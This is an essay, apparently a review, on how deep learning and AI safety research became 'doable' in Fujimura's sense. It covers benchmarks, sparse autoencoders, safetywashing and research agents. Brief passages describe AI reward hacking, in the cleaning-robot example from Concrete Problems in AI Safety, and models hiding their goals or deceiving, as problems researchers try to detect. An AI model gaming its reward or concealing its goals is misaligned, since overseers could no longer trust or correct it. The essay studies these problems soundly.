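In cancer research, standardization let ordinary laboratories do much the same work as leading ones. In AI, standardization made models cheap to use and adapt, but the cost of training the largest ones rose steeply. Koch and Peterson estimate that training Llama 2, which Meta gave away in 2023, would cost one to two million dollars from scratch, far more than most university groups could afford. François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, told them in an interview that companies already had training runs costing $100 million.

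This moved power toward companies. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Companies and elite universities also produced most of the benchmarks the field used, so they strongly influenced what counted as progress. After its 2020 model GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code. Diaz-Rodriguez adds that reviewers often expect large experiments even when a small one would test the idea, which favors laboratories that can afford them.

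Donoho rejects the idea that big companies have a monopoly on AI research. He thinks the field's strength lies in shared data, shared code and open contests, which any discipline can adopt. This is a fair description of how academics build on one another's work, but it applies less well to the largest models, because open contests do little for groups that cannot afford to enter them.

### Momentum or results?

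The rise of deep learning can be read in two ways. In the first, researchers followed momentum and neglected alternatives that might have done as well. Donoho comes close to this reading when he argues that other designs, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have matched AlexNet's 2012 jump in performance, and that the investment would then have gone to them and produced "generations of improved descendants". An anonymous scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives creativity, inclusiveness and resilience as reasons to keep pursuing several approaches.

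The other reading is that researchers followed results. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a researcher with about 25 years in the field recalls that machine learning "actually started to work" around 2012. Koch and Peterson also report that other kinds of model could not use graphics processors and large datasets as fully as deep learning could. If they are right, Donoho's alternatives might have won in 2012 and then fallen behind. Matching one old score with hindsight does not show that a method would have kept improving for ten years.

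The benchmark results support the second reading, at least for the start of the surge. Many experts disfavored statistical speech recognition in 1987 and neural networks in 2012 when those methods won, so momentum cannot explain why people turned to them. Outsiders could also check the scores, which was harder with the early oncogene data. However, a score covers only what the benchmark measures and does not show how well a rival method would have done with the same money.

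Following the crowd can also be sensible. In *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) define how far an idea is worth pursuing as the expected value of the knowledge minus the expected cost of the work. A method that lowers the cost can therefore justify a project even if the idea is no more promising than before. The paper discusses scientists who use deep learning as a tool, but the same calculation applies to AI researchers choosing a method. Shared code and pretrained models made deep learning easier to take up, so it became a better choice for each newcomer as the bandwagon grew. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn that ease and speed can also lead scientists to overrate an idea, which they call an "illusion of pursuitworthiness".

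### What happened to the diminishing returns

If momentum alone had carried deep learning, progress should have slowed as the easy gains ran out. Chollet thought this was already happening when he spoke to Koch and Peterson. He said training runs had become 100 times more expensive for models that were perhaps twice as good, and that runs costing $1 billion or $10 billion might add only 20 percent. "At some point we will have to explore new things," he said.

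Models have improved far more than that forecast suggested, although "20 percent better" does not refer to a fixed measure. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent when allowed to use tools.

Open problems in mathematics are an independent test of AI, because mathematicians posed them for their own reasons and whether a proof is valid does not depend on what is fashionable in AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

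Chollet was partly right about the need for new directions. Engdahl reports that by early 2025 researchers were questioning the reliance on ever larger training runs. OpenAI had found that models did better when they used more computing power while answering a question, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had greatly reduced its computing needs through design changes. Researchers found these new directions within deep learning before the old one stopped producing gains. These results make it hard to argue that the field was merely following a fashion, but they do not show whether a neglected approach could have done as well, because nobody gave one comparable resources.

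### Does AI narrow the range of topics in science?

Deep learning has also spread to other sciences as a research tool, where it could narrow the range of problems scientists choose to study. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, list the features that make a scientific problem suitable for AI, including large datasets, clear measures of success and experiments that researchers can repeat. These features are much like Fujimura's conditions for a doable problem, although Channing and Ghosh do not cite her for them.

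Koch and Peterson's main example is predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Biologists had run a regular contest on this problem for years before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved it. Koch and Peterson point out that AlphaFold predicts the final shape without explaining how a protein folds into it. Biologists must now decide whether to keep working on that harder question or move on.

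The largest study of narrowing in research, by Hao and colleagues (2026), covers papers from 1980 to 2025. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that they found scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), the study also found that AI users received 4.84 times as many citations and that scientists engaged with each other 22 percent less. The narrowing is small compared with the large benefit to individuals. Productive scientists with good data may adopt AI first, which could explain some of that benefit.

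*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers before and after large language models arrived, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions of terms differ. The results vary by field:

| Field | Diversity of topics |
|---|---|
| Physics and mathematics | Practically flat |
| Computer science | Steady, almost linear decline |
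| Health and life sciences | Decline, much steeper after 2022 |

The decline in computer science is what one would expect from a bandwagon, and the analysis attributes it to the field gathering around deep learning and generative AI. The change in health and life sciences coincides with the arrival of large language models, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it. Much of the similarity between papers comes from their format rather than their topics, so the analysis also gives results with 105 stock phrases removed.

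Other evidence is mixed. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics than other research and has more citations and more retractions. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, found that health researchers who used deep learning were less likely to combine knowledge from different areas in new ways. Their papers received more citations on average, but the number varied more from paper to paper. Bianchini and colleagues also cite a study that found research became more diverse with Microsoft's Kinect, a gaming device that made it easy to record motion in three dimensions. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) concludes that AI can both enhance and constrain scientific creativity.

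AI's effect on which questions scientists choose may depend on how capable it is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI of limited or moderate power makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists stay there. They turn to more novel questions only when AI becomes powerful enough. If Gans is right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured in papers up to 2025 could weaken or reverse as scientists take up the stronger AI models of 2026.

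## How fairness and safety questions became doable research

Fairness and safety are harder to score than speech recognition because people disagree about what they mean. Fahimi and colleagues used Fujimura's account to study how computer scientists deal with this disagreement in fair AI, which is research on how to stop algorithms from discriminating in decisions such as lending and hiring. In 2022 they interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe, most of whom worked with the same EU-funded project as the interviewers.

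Critics say fair AI treats discrimination as a technical fault. They want computer scientists to work with social scientists and the people algorithms affect. Several of the ten agreed, but did little such collaboration in practice. Fahimi and colleagues trace the gap partly to how laboratories are organized.

### How fairness became measurable

Before about 2015, few computer scientists saw fairness as a research topic. One researcher remembered searching the internet for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair. Early fairness researchers won over their colleagues by training programs on biased datasets and showing which groups the programs discriminated against.

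Researchers then defined fairness metrics, which might compare how often a model approves loans for men and for women. They put these metrics into toolkits with methods for reducing bias and practical instructions. Fahimi and colleagues use Fujimura's word "package" for this step, but her standardized packages combine a theory with methods, and a toolkit has no theory of why discrimination happens.

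With a dataset and a metric, a laboratory could run experiments using the staff and skills it already had. Other computer scientists could compare the results, companies could request the metrics for their own systems, and regulators might one day accept them as a sign of compliance. Fahimi and colleagues warn that people may come to think something is unfair only if a metric captures it.

Studies with affected people fit into this arrangement much less well. They take extra time and skills, and projects usually last three to five years. One researcher said projects typically end before a real user gets involved. Another, who wanted to know how users would see an algorithm his group was designing, asked his colleagues to stand in for the users. A professor sent doctoral students to partner organizations for "short ethnographic studies", which lasted several days and involved no formal training.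 These shortcuts reduced articulation work, but a computer scientist's colleagues are unlikely to react to an algorithm as a rejected loan applicant would.

Fahimi and colleagues also criticize Fujimura for saying too little about conflict and unequal power among the groups in the social world. In one of their examples, researchers working with a bank could have built several credit models so that each user could choose the period over which to predict default, but the bank's budget covered only one. In another, an insurance company wanted to prepare for legislation on fairness and even to shape it. The people whom the models would score have no comparable influence in either example.

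Ten interviews cannot show how common such cases are, but these two support the criticism. The criticism applies less to Fujimura's 1988 paper, where she describes molecular biologists imposing their view on much of cancer research.

### Turning worries about AI into experiments

No published study appears to apply Fujimura's account to AI safety research, which is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The closest is a LessWrong post, *Toward safety case inspired basic research*, which introduces the concept of boundary objects to the field. The comparisons below with her levels and stages do not come from published work.

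Fujimura set out to explain a mismatch between which problems are important and which ones scientists choose to work on, and AI researchers show the same mismatch. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the "alignment problem", the risk that an advanced system will do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. (This is unrelated to Fujimura's alignment of levels.) About 54 percent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

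Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had tried to give such researchers something to do. They picked five problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

| Problem | How the robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Avoiding reward hacking | It closes its eyes so that it sees no mess |
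| Scalable oversight | It throws out someone's phone because people cannot check every decision |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | It cleans a factory as if it were an office |

Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments. To study side effects, researchers would have a simulated agent move a block through a room full of vases, with a new random layout each time, and see whether it learned to avoid the vases without being told to. A laboratory that already trained game-playing programs could do this with its existing staff and computers.

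The list also suited the social world of machine learning. It came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, who connected each problem to existing research. They set aside scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought could lead to needlessly speculative discussion.

Other researchers soon used the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated worlds, where standard learning algorithms earned the visible reward but failed when that reward left out something the designers wanted. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), researchers who improve programs by a process like natural selection adopted all five problems for their own field.

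Academic opinion took longer to change. David Krueger, an AI professor, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered work on AI alignment "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Transformer links the change to the idea of transformative AI becoming mainstream, so better-defined problems can explain only part of it.

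### Sparse autoencoders as a standardized package

Sparse autoencoders illustrate Fujimura's stages well because they joined a theory to a method that many laboratories could copy. The theory starts from the difficulty of saying what a neuron does when it responds to unrelated inputs. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

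*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered the explanation that a network can store more features, such as "this text is in Korean", than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. This works as long as few features occur at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the simplest case, where a network stores two features in one number. It could record one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. If the two rarely occur together, a simple nonlinear rule recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear rule misses at least half of the variation in each.

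A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the overlapping features. It rewrites the model's internal activity, a list of numbers *x*, as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction that represents one feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is. Training reduces the sum of the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the *f* values. The penalty pushes most of these values to zero.

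Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion data points from a layer of 512 neurons. They focused on a version with 4,096 features, which separately represent DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and much else, according to Anthropic's summary, *Towards monosemanticity*.

Other laboratories could build on this work without repeating all of it. Bricken and colleagues included an appendix of advice on training autoencoders for readers who wanted to apply the method. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders already trained on its open Gemma 2 models, so laboratories did not have to train their own. Anyone could type a sentence into the website Neuronpedia and see which features it activated. These tools had much the same role as the free probes and mail-order enzymes in cancer research.

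The package also appealed to several audiences. It offered academics a new way to study neural networks and gave safety researchers hope of detecting dangerous behavior by examining a model's internals. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted up to 34 million features, including some that responded to the same idea in different languages and in images.

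Many papers followed. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had reviewed 138 studies on language processing alone. A good number of these propose new autoencoder designs, which researchers can compare by how accurately each reconstructs a model's activity with few active features.

But accurate reconstruction does not show that the features are the right ones. Bricken and colleagues looked for a satisfactory measure of success but found none, because nobody knows a real model's true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an artificial test with 128 known features, where one common design recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50. In a real model, researchers could not detect such a failure by checking the results against known features.

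### DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, published negative results on sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. The team tested this on detecting harmful user requests, a task that other people cared about and that had clear right answers.

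The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The team trained each method on 4,046 examples and used 3,850 of different kinds to test how well it handled unfamiliar requests. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

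The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as closing brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. The team fixed this before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested autoencoders under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to win, recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against.

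Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They speculated that the field had "over-invested" in the method, though they did not call it useless. Fujimura's account fits the rush into sparse autoencoders better than this move away from them. The team changed direction because of the evidence, even though it had built tools and done earlier work on the method. The change was easier because the better method also took fewer resources.

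Researchers have continued to study sparse autoencoders and have raised more doubts about their evaluation scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting points. Shi and colleagues reported that the partly random versions scored nearly as well on several evaluations.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also report a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated directly from the model's activity scored 84.5, against 42.3 for one calculated from autoencoder features. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend simple probes when researchers already know what they are looking for, and sparse autoencoders for discovering unexpected features.

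### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Benchmarks make safety research doable in the same way as they did speech recognition, but a model can score better on them simply by being more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. In these results a higher safety score always means a safer model:

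| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

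Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely followed model capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better score and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They add that researchers may describe ordinary work as safety research to attract grants. Applicants for cancer grants had a similar reason to mention oncogenes.

Small choices in measurement can matter a lot. Ren and colleagues tested two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found that one had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy and the other 20.1 percent.

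A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, however it got there. Ren and colleagues conclude that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. That is sensible advice, although the correlations come from models from 2024 and earlier and may have changed. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because the benchmark may still measure nothing useful.

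### Measurable or important?

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most safety researchers choose easy problems over those that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to people looking for their keys under the streetlight, the image that Yann LeCun had used against critics of deep learning.

Researchers who prefer measurable problems reply that vague ones give them no way to find out when they are wrong. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues on similar grounds for publishing papers, because publishing brings quick feedback, and suggests that a lack of concrete problems keeps excellent researchers away. Ren and colleagues go further and call theorizing about AI alignment "counterproductive" as a guide to research. Anthropic's alignment researchers acknowledge the difficulty on both sides. They need technical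 work they can do today, but they expect AI to have transformed the world by the time the worst risks arrive.

Sparse autoencoders give each side some support. For more than a year, many researchers improved reconstruction scores that turned out to be poor measures of usefulness, much as Wentworth would predict. But another measurable task, detecting harmful requests, exposed the weakness when browsing through interesting features had not. The two sides still disagree about how closely today's tasks resemble the future danger. A method that recognizes harmful requests may not recognize a model that is hiding its goals, and nobody can test this until such a model exists or researchers build a convincing imitation.

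### What AI agents make doable

AI agents that carry out research could change which problems are doable. Like DNA synthesizers, they reduce the work that experiments require, but someone still has to check the results, which is easiest when a computer can do it. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude sped up more than 30 open-source models of biological molecules about fourfold on average, in just under four weeks. A computer can time each new version and compare its output with the original's.

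Mathematics has the same advantage when researchers write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI has already helped resolve many well-known open problems in 2026, and some mathematicians want to bring their methods to safety. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers a repository of open problems and advises mathematicians to take one and "strip it down to the simplest interesting case". It also points to a collection of Lean proofs that includes verdicts on submitted solutions, and lists mentoring programs, institutes and funders.

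This covers all three of Fujimura's levels. It would also suit AI agents, which can try many proofs while Lean rejects the invalid ones. But Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so people still have to judge whether those assumptions describe a real AI system.

Research on sparse autoencoders is only partly checkable in this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 system in which an AI agent tests descriptions of features, for instance by predicting when a feature will be active. Establishing that the model uses the feature as described is harder. If the test scores are misleading, agents could produce thousands of wrong descriptions as easily as right ones.

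The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), between safety research that he thinks resembles normal science and kinds that are especially hard to evaluate. In the comments on the essay, he says it is very possible that research on making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate. He also expects companies to work hard on improving evaluation wherever poor evaluation limits profitable automation. That work could help safety research too, though perhaps too late.

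The evidence from 2026 is mostly about what AI can do, not how it affects which problems researchers choose. Fujimura's account suggests that researchers will move toward problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, especially if funders and journals continue to reward quick results. This could be tested over the next few years by comparing the growth in safety papers whose results a computer can check with the growth in those that need expert judgment.
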